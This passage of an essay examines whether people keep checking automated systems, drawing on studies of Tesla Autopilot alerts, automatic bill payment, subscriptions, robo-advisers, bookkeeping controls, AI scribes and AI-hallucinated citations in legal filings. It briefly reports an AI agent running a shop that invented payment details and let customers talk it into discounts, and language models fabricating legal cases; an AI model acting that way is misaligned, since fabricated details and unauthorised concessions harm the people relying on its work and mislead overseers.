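Many partly automated cars check whether the driver is paying attention and, if not, give a reminder, then stronger alarms. IIHS and MIT studied how people respond to these warnings by lending a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Autopilot at that time measured attention only by detecting small turning forces on the steering wheel. If a driver ignored the warnings for long enough, it would stop the car and disable Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

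According to IIHS, the volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In roughly half of them, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Cameras showed that around the time of the alerts, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned to stop the alerts with a quick nudge of the wheel and go back to what they were doing. A carmaker that looked only at escalations would wrongly conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive. IIHS's president said drivers would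 learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" if that was what the system taught them.

Like a click on an approval prompt, the nudge is weak evidence that someone is paying attention. It may still help by breaking up long lapses, which are more dangerous than short ones. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive moments between them are of little use.

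A system that watches the driver's eyes is probably harder to satisfy this way. To get full marks for its reminders in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a system must give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds of the driver looking away. It must then add a third kind, or start slowing the car, before the 20-second mark. Some of the 14 systems rated in March 2024 met this standard, but none met all the requirements for monitoring the driver. The BMW system, for instance, didn't react when testers covered its camera.

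Reuters' *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* (2022), which covers an IIHS survey, reports that regular users of partial automation said they were more likely to eat or text with it on. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users had been locked out of the system at some point, according to CBT News. Yet most owners don't seem to mind such measures. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, the vast majority of drivers who had received reminders called them helpful, though some also found them annoying.

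Carmakers can also leave drivers part of the steering. Some systems switch off when a driver turns the wheel, while others allow small adjustments. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers accustomed to the second kind were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. Among the 1,260 owners surveyed, those with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel in some situations, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. The two groups owned different makes of car, so they may have differed in other ways too, and the survey recorded only what they said they would do. Shared steering might also make automation more acceptable to keen drivers, just as keen cooks didn't object to a machine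 they could control.

### Sleeping drivers and cars without pedals

By September 2026, 43 Tesla drivers had been filmed asleep at the wheel, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). A member of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes his request as a call for action against misuse of both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. In November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described dozens of dangerous cases in the US and Canada.

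These cases prove that the safeguards sometimes fail, but they don't show how often. Falling asleep at the wheel of a Tesla could be rare, or the forty-three videos could be a small sample of a common habit. People fall asleep while driving ordinary cars too. The videos also don't show whether the sleepers found driving tedious or were tired from a night shift.

In 2024, Reagan and colleagues suggested that safety ratings could encourage better monitoring in the absence of regulation. Ratings can influence which cars people buy and how companies design them, but they don't prohibit weak systems. According to Popa, regulators in Europe have approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked them to keep confidential. This confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system detects a sleeping driver.

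Driverless cars remove the driver's supervision altogether. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a US proposal to drop the requirement for brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation. Companies are already putting such vehicles on the road. In September 2026, Techdirt reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had received a federal exemption from existing safety standards, and that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis in Austin violated those standards. The company, not the user, decides to remove human checking, as with the new default in Claude Code.

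Passengers can still decide whether to ride in an autonomous car. In an AAA survey cited by Autonomous Vehicle International, 60% of people said they were afraid to use one, so many may keep driving even a commute they dislike. As that fear fades, someone who loves driving could take a robotaxi to work all week and drive her own car on Sunday. She would then watch the road only when driving for pleasure, even if she never became a less careful driver.

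## Money: bills, investments and bookkeeping

Someone who stops reading her bank statements can pay for a forgotten subscription for years without anything going visibly wrong, whereas a driver who looks away at the wrong moment may notice the mistake within seconds. Money is also a useful test because people feel so differently about the tasks it involves. Few enjoy paying an electricity bill, but some pick shares as a hobby and are proud of the results. That range may help explain why people in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues were so divided on personal finance. Companies also keep records of payments, so economists can see what people do in the months and years after they automate a payment.

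### Electricity bills that nobody has to open

With automatic bill payment, a company takes the money from a customer's account each month, so the customer can still read the bill but no longer has to. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether people use more electricity once they can ignore what it costs. He used 16 years of records from a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, including more than 14 million monthly bills for homes and 3 million for businesses (Duke Today, *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment*, 2015). He compared customers' use before and after they enrolled with that of customers who paid by hand.

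Homes used 4.0% more electricity after enrolling in automatic payment, and businesses used as much as 8.1% more. Duke Today puts the cost to the utility's residential customers at $1.6 million in 2010. The average American household's electricity bill had reached roughly $156 a month by late 2025, according to ACEEE, an energy-efficiency organisation. If the 4% effect still holds, a household that pays that bill automatically spends about $6 a month on extra electricity.

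Billing records don't show who reads a bill, so Sexton had to infer the loss of attention from the rise in consumption. Customers also chose when to enrol, and a couple with a new baby might sign up to save time in the same month that they start running the washing machine more. But low-income customers on budget billing, which evens out seasonal peaks in the bill, also used more, by 6.7%. Even if they read every bill, they couldn't see what the air conditioning had cost in July.

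The larger effect on businesses doesn't fit the stakes-and-trust hypothesis well, since a business usually has more money at stake than a household. Perhaps a clerk used to see the bill and could complain about it, and nobody took over that role when payment became automatic.

In *E-ZTax*, Finkelstein measured attention more directly by asking drivers what they had just paid in road tolls. Of 214 people who had driven to an antiques show in Massachusetts, 85% of those who paid electronically got the amount wrong, compared with 31% of those who paid cash. A gap also appeared in a telephone survey of people who regularly crossed the Hudson River, where the figures were 83% and 40%.

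Finkelstein also collected toll histories for 123 roads, bridges and tunnels. She estimated that once about 60% of payments were electronic, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would have been with cash alone. The authorities' toll decisions also became less sensitive to the timing of elections. So when enough people stop looking at a price, whoever sets it may raise it. Where everyone pays the same toll, drivers who still use cash would pay the increase too.

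### Credit cards on the minimum payment

Credit card holders in the UK must pay a minimum each month, usually the month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance, or a small fixed sum if that is larger. They can have the bank pay it automatically and still make extra payments by hand. *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) followed 3,311 cards whose holders switched to automatic minimum payments in 2013 or 2014, along with similar cards whose holders didn't.

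Automation cut missed payments from about 12% of months to 1%. But many people who had often paid more than the minimum stopped doing so. The share of months in which people paid only the minimum rose from 19% to 52%, and the researchers estimate that switching lowered payments by about 40%, or £148 on average. (They read the 40% from a coefficient of about −0.4 in a logarithmic model, which strictly means a fall of about a third.) In their simulations, the extra borrowing accounted for 8.4% of all interest and fees in the credit card market.

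Someone who expects a few lean months might choose the minimum payment because of them, and would have paid less anyway. Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to rule this out by using how often other people in the same postcode district switched, and found an effect at least as large. But a field experiment suggests that lack of money matters more than they allow. *The semblance of success in nudging consumers to pay down credit card debt* (2025) reports what happened when the option of paying the minimum automatically was hidden. Six months later, the share of cardholders who paid exactly the minimum was 23% lower, but their debt hadn't fallen significantly. Many had set an automatic payment only slightly above the minimum, and others had skipped automatic payment and missed more bills. The study concludes that the best explanation is that cardholders often had little cash, in which case looking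 at the balance more often would have made no difference.

Wang (2024), in *To Pay or Autopay?*, studied why people automate bill payment. An American card company changed how many applicants had to link a bank account, and it immediately asked those who linked one whether they wanted automatic payment. One change lowered autopay enrolment by 19 percentage points and another raised it by 13. People who applied just before and just after a change presumably found paying bills equally tedious, so D for this chore depended heavily on whether the question appeared at a convenient moment. The first choice usually lasted at least ten months.

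Some of these customers did stay involved. The app could automatically pay only the minimum or the full balance, but in a quarter of the months with automatic payment switched on, the customer paid an amount in between. A person must have intervened in most of those payments.

### Subscriptions and charges that nobody ordered

Electricity use and card debt don't give a catch rate, because using more power or borrowing more isn't necessarily a mistake. Subscriptions come closer to giving one, because paying for something one no longer wants is clearly a mistake. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studied ten American services that renew every month unless the customer cancels. When customers' cards expire or get lost, they usually have to enter new card details to continue. Cancellations jumped in those months for all ten services.

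Einav and colleagues used the size of the jump to estimate the probability that a subscriber considers, in an ordinary month, whether she still wants the service. The average was 0.18, and the estimates ranged from 0.04 to 0.50 across the services. If we treat each unwanted renewal as an error, c is 0.18 and U is 0.82, because the renewal is fully automatic. At that rate, a subscriber takes between five and six months on average to cancel a service she no longer values, and about two years for the service with the lowest estimate. The researchers calculate that this inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average.

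The same data also fit a model in which people notice the subscription every month but find cancelling too much trouble. In that model, the effect on revenue is even larger (120%). Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, but they call their evidence circumstantial.

In either model, dislike of the task can't explain the jump. A subscriber feels much the same about her bills in the month her card expires as in the month before, but now she has to do something. This suggests a fourth explanation for lost checking, besides drudgery, stakes and trust, and the tedium of checking itself. Someone who wrote a cheque for the electricity had to look at the amount, so she checked the bill in the course of paying it. When the bank took over the payments, she no longer had to look, even if she cared about the money as much as ever.

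People who have an occasion to check their bills can still miss a great deal. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has investigated "cramming", in which companies add charges for unauthorised services to phone bills. The FCC's *Cramming* estimates that 15 to 20 million American households received such charges on their landline bills each year, and that only one victim in 20 may have been aware of them. In one case, only 20 of the 17,384 people billed for a service had used it. The FCC's *Testimony of Travis LeBlanc* to the US Senate explains that the charges were small, badly described or buried in bills several pages long.

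The one-in-20 figure comes from an expert's survey for a single legal case, so it is a rough guide. If c for this kind of charge was already about 0.05, automatic payment could lower it by at most five percentage points. Automatic payment could do more harm with errors that people used to notice, such as a bill three times the usual size.

### Who lets a machine invest

People are more likely to identify with investing than with any other part of money management. A post on the personal finance blog Monevator tells people who manage their own investments that "whatever you achieve you'll take 100% of the credit". Leung and colleagues found that this internal attribution, or crediting results to oneself, was behind resistance to bread machines and automatic fishing rods. This suggests that hobby investors will resist robo-advisers, programs that recommend or manage portfolios.

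A Canadian survey fits that prediction. Investment Executive reports that robo-adviser users were more likely than people who traded for themselves or had a human adviser to say they weren't interested in personal finance. They were also more likely to find financial jargon confusing, so they may have wanted help more than relief from a chore.

Evidence from an Indian brokerage suggests the opposite. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) found that the customers who adopted its robo-adviser tended to be more active investors with more money in their accounts. They logged in more often after adopting it. But this robo-adviser was an interactive tool for improving a portfolio, and people who like investing may welcome a tool that leaves them in control.

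In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a French service that also leaves the decisions to people. The service proposes a way to invest an employee's workplace savings and emails the employee when the portfolio has drifted too far from the target. Nothing changes unless the employee agrees. Of nearly 650,000 employees whose firms had been offered the service, 14,635 had subscribed by November 2018. The researchers compared subscribers with people who had started to sign up and then stopped.

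Subscribers logged in an extra 0.3 times per month, against an average of about once a month, and the increase lasted. After an alert, they closed roughly three quarters of the gap between their shareholdings and the target. Clients of a large American robo-adviser that manages the whole portfolio spent less time on their investments after joining. The two services attract different customers, but the contrast again suggests that people check their investments when the system gives them a decision to make.

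Keeping people involved cost very little in the French case. If the service had made every adjustment itself, returns would have been about 0.025% a year higher, which is €3 on the median account of €12,918. (Brière works for the asset manager whose accounts the study used.)

It's less clear that all this attention served as checking. Subscribers were least likely to follow the robot's advice when markets were falling, in late 2018 and early 2020. Some may have had good reasons, but others may have panicked. Bianchi and Brière cite research on loans between individuals in which people who interfered with an automated adviser got worse results. An enthusiast who overrides a program every week is paying attention, but may add errors as well as stop them.

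### Invoices, expense claims and loans

Bookkeepers handle other people's money, so companies use controls that don't depend on the bookkeeper finding the work interesting. These controls matter more as software takes over routine tasks, such as submitting and approving expense claims.

The most familiar control is reconciliation, in which a person or program compares the company's records with the bank's. Suppose an AI agent pays a £1,200 invoice correctly but records it as £12,000. The two records will differ by £10,800, which reveals the mistake. If the agent instead pays and records £12,000, the records will match and reconciliation won't reveal the mistake. To catch it, the company has to compare the payment with the original order.

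Wheeler and colleagues mention an AI agent that ran a small shop for a month. It invented payment details, priced goods below cost, and let customers talk it into discounts they shouldn't have had. If invented details send a customer's money to the wrong place, the books will show a sale with no matching receipt. The discounts and low prices are harder to spot because the customer pays exactly what the agent asked, so every sale reconciles and the shop keeps losing money until someone investigates.

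| Control | What it can catch as a matter of routine | What still needs a person who knows or cares |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Payments that are missing from one record or differ between the two | A wrong payment, correctly recorded |
| Matching invoices with orders and deliveries | Wrong prices or quantities, and repeated invoices | Whether a consultant's 30 hours of work really took place |
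| Fraud alerts | Purchases that are unusual for the account | Small, regular charges, and answering the alert |
| Audit | A mistake that affects many entries | A single wrong payment among thousands |
| The account balance | A loss large enough to make other payments fail | A slow loss that looks like ordinary spending |

An audit is better at catching some machine errors than human ones, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a company makes 12,000 payments a year and an auditor examines 60 of them at random. If a clerk got one payment wrong, the chance that it is in the sample is 0.5%. If an AI agent made the same mistake in 5% of payments, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. But audits usually take place months after the money has gone.

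In lending, losses in the accounts are a poor guide to an AI system's mistakes. Workers rated processing loan applications as fairly pointless, so on the drudgery hypothesis checking is likely to lapse there. If the system approves someone who can't repay, the lender finds out when the payments stop, but rejecting someone who would have repaid leaves no trace in the accounts. The lender will discover that mistake only if someone reads the rejected applications or an applicant complains. A lender that relied on its losses to reveal errors could therefore refuse thousands of good customers without noticing.

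The studies of household bills can't show how often office staff catch the errors in the right-hand column. The closest evidence, Sexton's finding on businesses, isn't reassuring. Their electricity use rose about twice as much as households' once nobody had to handle the bill.

### Approvals for agents that pay

Wheeler and colleagues note that AI agents can already book travel and complete online payments. Decisions about what such an agent should have to ask first can draw partly on older kinds of automatic payment, which handle consent very differently. The French robo-adviser does nothing until the client agrees. The American card company that Wang studied sends an alert before it takes the money, and the customer can cancel up to three days before the due date, so silence counts as consent. A subscription usually renews without new approval until the card stops working.

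The French arrangement kept people looking, but it asked them for a decision only occasionally. An agent that asked about every bus fare would probably train its user to say yes, as frequent approval prompts seem to do with programmers. It would be better for the agent to ask only when it is about to pay someone new or spend more than usual, and for standing permissions to expire. Einav and colleagues estimate that if subscribers had to make an active choice every six months, sellers would lose 45% of the extra revenue they gain from inattention. Sexton has suggested that electricity customers approve each monthly payment with one click.

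Asking someone to approve a payment with a click helps only if the request contains something she can judge. A householder who hasn't had a plumber in will stop at "Pay £840 to Harris Plumbing?" But if she has, and a fraudster has replaced the plumber's bank details with his own, she will approve the payment because the name and amount are what she expects. Her bank could compare the account number with the one she paid last time, and that check wouldn't depend on her interest in the bill.

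Bad deals are harder to catch than fraudulent ones. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents bargained with each other, and consumers whose agents ran on weaker models could end up systematically worse off. In such a deal, the seller is genuine and the payment matches the agreed price, so only a buyer who knows what the item usually costs has a reason to refuse. A keen collector of old cameras is more likely to know the usual price than someone who has asked an agent to find a cheaper broadband contract.

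## Writing: stories, emails, legal filings and clinical notes

Most writing has no second record to check it against, the way a company can check its payments against the bank's records, so an error lasts until somebody reads closely enough to notice. Writing is also a single skill that people use for tasks they value very differently. A lawyer might write poems, legal arguments and time sheets. If people check AI's work more carefully when they identify with the task, she should be most careful with the poems and least careful with the time sheets.

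### Artists who want to stay in control

Of the 125 creative professionals who told Anthropic that they wanted to stay in control of their work, 48% were writers and 21% were visual artists. Some gave examples of the AI taking the lead. One artist put the concepts at "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. But a gamebook writer said the AI hardly ever drove the creative decisions. Anthropic doesn't report how many writers gave up control.

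Letting an AI lead is also different from failing to check it. A novelist who takes a plot twist from a chatbot may have rejected nine others first. The speed of the work is a better reason to worry. Almost all the creatives (97%) said AI saved them time, and one web content writer had gone from 2,000 polished words a day to well over 5,000. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time for drafting, fact-checking and revising each thousand words from four hours to about an hour and a half. The writer may still check as much as before if AI saves enough time on drafting, but there is less time to spare.

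Seventy percent of these people also mentioned managing how their peers judged their use of AI, and a map artist didn't want the business associated with it. Someone can want to be seen as the author without wanting to do an author's work, and only wanting to do the work would lead her to read a draft closely.

### Signing without feeling like the author

Draxler and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, separated these two wishes. In July 2022, they asked 30 people to each produce four postcards from New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves and used GPT-3, an early language model, for the other three. They changed up to 30 words of one AI postcard, chose another from a set of three, and accepted the last unchanged. They tended to feel that the AI postcards belonged to the AI, and being allowed to edit didn't reliably change this. But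 for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author.

Some of them may simply not have thought of crediting a program. In a second study, with 96 people, the form listed the AI as a possible author, and 71 people selected it. The other 25 still left it out. When the researchers said that a person called Sasha had written the text, 17 left Sasha out. (The paper reports a test statistic of 31.92 for this difference, but a paired test on these counts can't give more than 8, so the difference may be due to chance.)

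Leung and colleagues theorize that a baker values a loaf because she learns something about her own skill from it. People learned nothing about their own skill from the postcards, but most signed them anyway. A signature on an AI-written text is therefore weak evidence that the signer cared about it, let alone checked it. The postcards were trivial, though, and people may hesitate more before they put their name to a novel.

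Tools can make people feel more like authors by making them do more. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier research in which people felt more ownership of a text when they worked in an AI's suggestions by hand than when software inserted them. Placing each sentence by hand could also help with checking, because it gives people a chance to read it, just as writing a cheque made people look at the bill. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) mentions a system that tracked which parts of a text came from the AI. It increased writers' sense of ownership by leading them to think about what the AI had contributed.

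### Copying the answer or taking the idea

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, directly compared analytical and creative writing. Their 47 participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and did one task of each kind about it. Each person saw an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks. The researchers then measured how closely people's answers resembled the suggestion, using answers from people who hadn't seen it as a baseline.

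In the analytical task, people who saw the suggestion shared 12.8% of their vocabulary with it, compared with 10.4% for those who didn't. In the creative task the figures were 8.7% and 8.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analytical suggestion was a complete answer, while the creative one was a list of points. Wording is easier to borrow from finished prose than from bullet points, so the results may reflect this difference in format rather than people guarding their creative work more closely.

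People's own accounts suggest that they didn't avoid using the suggestion in the creative task. About equal numbers saw it in the creative and analytical tasks, but of the 37 who said they had used it, 22 had seen it in the creative task and 15 in the analytical one. They more often described taking direction from it than taking words. A measure of shared vocabulary will make people look more independent than they were if they borrowed an idea and wrote it up in their own words.

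Welzel and Vincent made sure the suggestions were accurate, so their study measures how much people adopted but can't show how often people catch errors. A suggestion that confused the story's policeman with the wanted man would have shown whether people compared it with what they had read. To learn whether people check creative work more carefully, we would need such errors in both tasks, with suggestions in the same format.

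### Emails, proposals and cover letters

Wheeler and colleagues found in a survey that routine messages are among the things people are most willing to hand over to AI. How often people edit an AI's drafts before sending them is an unreliable measure of how carefully they check them. An office worker who changes "Hi" to "Dear" in every email edits 100% of her drafts, but she may never notice that one of them gives the wrong day for a meeting.

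Stigma may cause much of this kind of editing. A salesperson told Anthropic that colleagues could tell when AI had written an email, and felt slighted that the sender was "too lazy" to write personally. Fear of that reaction gives a sender a reason to make the draft sound more like herself, but not to check the prices in it.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, recorded how 176 people, all with degrees, used AI suggestions in their writing. Each participant wrote a business email without AI, and a project proposal and a cover letter with it, in varying order. The AI offered one sentence at a time when asked, and the writer could accept it with a single key. About 30% of the words in the finished proposals and cover letters came from the AI.

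People felt less ownership of the AI-assisted proposal and cover letter than of the email, by 1.03 and 0.85 points respectively on a seven-point scale that included a question about responsibility. They also made fewer edits, which could mean they checked less. But the software counted edits from keystrokes, and someone who accepts a sentence with one key types less even if she reads it carefully. People spent about as long on the assisted tasks as on the email, so they weren't simply rushing. The three texts were also different kinds of writing, and a cover letter may feel less personal than an email for reasons unrelated to AI.

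A second comparison in the study avoids the last problem. Half the participants, chosen at random, had supplied a sample of their writing, and the AI imitated their style. They felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, and AI sentences made up about five percentage points more of their text. The number of edits didn't differ reliably between the groups. If a sense of authorship made people more critical of an AI's sentences, we might have expected this group to accept fewer of them or rework them more.

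Sentences in a writer's own style may also need less correction, so accepting more of them could be reasonable. The study didn't plant errors to test this, but it found that without style matching, the AI sometimes expressed more confidence and used more superlatives than the rest of the letter supported. These sentences were fluent enough for writers to accept, and an applicant who accepts one may have to defend the claim in an interview.

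### How invented cases reach a court

A legal brief supports its arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model can produce a convincing name, court and page number for a decision that doesn't exist, or attribute an invented quotation to a real one. The brief reads well either way, so somebody has to look up the decision and read it to find these errors. Research tools that retrieve real documents reduce the risk but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put these tools' hallucination rates at 17% to 33%.

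By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in legal filings contained 2,334 cases from around the world (Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, doesn't consider this total large. It covers only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, and the number of fake citations in filings is necessarily higher, according to his *AI Hallucination Cases* page. A barrister's separate count of suspected and confirmed cases in the UK reached 100 in October (Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

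The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Some of the drop may disappear as he finds more cases. He added 150 in about six weeks after 10 October, when the total was 2,184, and at least 33 of those must date from before the fourth quarter, which has only 117 so far.

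Even a real decline in cases wouldn't mean that lawyers check more. The number of cases depends on how many filings AI helps to write, how often it invents something, how often the person filing misses it, and how often an opponent or judge catches it. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which would invent things less often. Lawyers could be catching the same share of errors as before, or a smaller share because they have come to trust the tools.

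In October, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, broke down the database's 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Someone who sues without a lawyer may have a home or a job at stake, so high stakes don't guarantee an effective check, but that person may also not know how to look up a decision. Lawyers do know how, and their entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

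### The brief in Delaware

One of these lawyers represented the plaintiffs in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery over the advance payment of legal fees. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool, which he used to help draft and shorten his arguments. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the faulty brief without verifying the citations himself.

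In January 2026, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The cases it cited were real, so searching for their names would not have revealed the errors. The next day, the lawyer admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

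The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training on the ethics of AI. The judge, Lori Will, treated these precautions as a reason not to punish the firm, and in November ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. She didn't send him for more training because he had already taken several courses and led some of the firm's own.

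Ignorance can't explain this failure. Three people could have caught the errors before the brief was filed, and each may have relied on the others. Dislike of the work is a plausible cause, since verifying citations is tedious and lawyers with junior staff often pass it to them. But haste or trust in the tool could have had the same effect, and we don't know from the account how the lawyer felt about the task.

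Trust is a less likely explanation for the correction, because by then he knew that the tool had made things up. Other lawyers have also failed to check properly after a warning. Masnick (2026) describes a group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. In Oregon, one side deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. Embarrassment may matter here as well as tedium, because a lawyer who rereads every decision may have to drop the argument too.

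### What the penalties encourage

Fines may not be enough to make checking worthwhile. The median sum in the American entries for lawyers that list one is $3,000, according to Vaquill AI. Suppose a brief cites 20 decisions, each takes ten minutes to verify, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. A full check costs $1,000. If she cared only about a $3,000 fine, the check would pay for itself only if it lowered her chance of being fined by at least 33 percentage points. Few lawyers are likely to face a risk that high, so a fine of this size gives them little reason to check.

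Besides the fine, lawyers can lose their clients' cases and be suspended from practice. But several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest once the problem came up. In November 2026, Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases, along with other violations (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*). Such penalties encourage lawyers to admit mistakes but may do less to make them look for mistakes beforehand.

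Making more people responsible is another possible remedy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ordered every lawyer named in the signature blocks of two filings with defective AI citations to explain why it shouldn't sanction them. That gives a second or third signer a reason to read the citations, whether or not she enjoys it. This remedy will work only if she doesn't assume another signer has already read them.

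### Notes that doctors sign

For many doctors, writing up a visit is a chore within a job they regard as a calling. An AI scribe records the conversation with the patient and drafts the note, which the doctor is supposed to correct and sign. The draft might contain a serious error, such as a missing allergy, a dose of 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15, or an examination that never took place, and it would still read smoothly. The doctor can check it against her memory of the visit, but if she leaves her notes until the evening, she may have seen 20 more patients by then.

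Clinics can easily record how long doctors spend editing and how much they change, but these figures are as ambiguous for notes as for emails. If a doctor makes half as many edits after six months, the software may have improved, she may have stopped caring about its style, or she may have stopped reading. Comparing the drafts with the recordings gives a better measure. Suppose a clinic does this for 1,000 drafts and finds 50 serious errors, 20 of which remain in the signed notes. The doctors caught 30 of the 50, so c is 0.6. If they use the scribe for 80% of visits, U is 0.8 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.32, although only 2% of the AI-drafted notes contain an uncorrected serious error.

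The same comparison could distinguish between the three explanations for reduced checking, because doctors care about some parts of a note more than others. If doctors check less when the material is tedious, they should miss more errors in the list of medicines than in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. If they check more carefully when mistakes could do harm, they should read the doses closely, however dull the list is, because a wrong dose can injure the patient. If they find checking itself a chore, they should miss errors in every part of the note, especially at the end of a long clinic.

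How carefully doctors check a note also depends on how much they think is at stake. A clinician who sees the note as paperwork for the insurer may approve it quickly, even though she would never be careless with a patient.

### Dull parts and valued parts of the same job

In the legal cases, high stakes, professional pride and training didn't stop lawyers from filing invented law. That partly answers the question such a comparison would settle. The Delaware lawyer also used AI for the argument, the part of the job that lawyers are supposed to value, and neglected the dull work of verifying it. Similarly, people who enjoy building software still approve a coding agent's commands with little scrutiny.

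It's less clear that lawyers check the valued parts any better. An opponent can prove in minutes that a quotation is invented, and the judge can then write a decision about it, which puts the case in Charlotin's database. If an AI leaves out the client's strongest argument and the lawyer doesn't notice, the client may lose without anyone learning why. We therefore can't tell from the database how closely lawyers check their arguments.

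Law firms could have two experienced lawyers compare the AI's drafts with the filed briefs and count how many of the wrong citations and weak arguments the original lawyer fixed. The two reviewers would have to agree on what counts as a weak argument, since that is partly a matter of opinion. If lawyers fixed most of the weak arguments but few of the wrong citations, that would suggest that identity does protect oversight. If they fixed few of either, weak arguments would be getting through too, even though outsiders see only the invented quotations.

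## What else decides whether people keep checking

If lawyers turned out to fix weak arguments but miss wrong citations, the reason might be effort rather than pride in the work. An experienced lawyer may spot a weak argument as she reads, but she has to stop and look up each citation. Chores and identity tasks differ in many ways besides how people feel about them. Mistakes may do more harm in one than in the other, or be easier to see. The machine may be more reliable at one, the check may take less effort, there may be less to check, and the checker may know more about the work. Any of these differences could change the catch rate even if drudgery had no effect.

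### When a check is worth the effort

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Some researchers had blamed it on mental shortcuts or misplaced trust, and it usually persisted even when the AI explained its answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. On this account, an explanation won't help if reading it takes as much work as doing the task.

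The researchers tested the idea on 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. People accepted more of its wrong answers when the mazes were harder. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where following a line is much easier than searching for the exit, but made no clear difference in smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. When the software turned the path blue where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

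In another experiment, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze for half the session and 50 cents for the other half. They accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. If the published estimate is in log-odds, as its size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at the one-cent rate. Everyone worked at both rates, so differences between people in how much they liked mazes can't explain the result.

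Higher stakes may also make people delegate less. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers.

Dull tasks often have low stakes, but tax returns, lists of medicines and legal citations are both dull and important. The effort of checking is even less closely related to how dull a task is. Checking the date of a meeting takes seconds, while comparing 200 invoices with their orders takes most of a day.

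### Cheap checks that catch less

Making a check easier doesn't always improve it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had extracted from science articles, and made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third group got a different AI's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

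| Help with checking | Average time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Approximate catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 40% |

The catch rates here are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. The paragraphs saved time by making the evidence easier to reach. The explanations saved more time, but people tended to adopt the AI's opinion instead of looking at evidence. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm.

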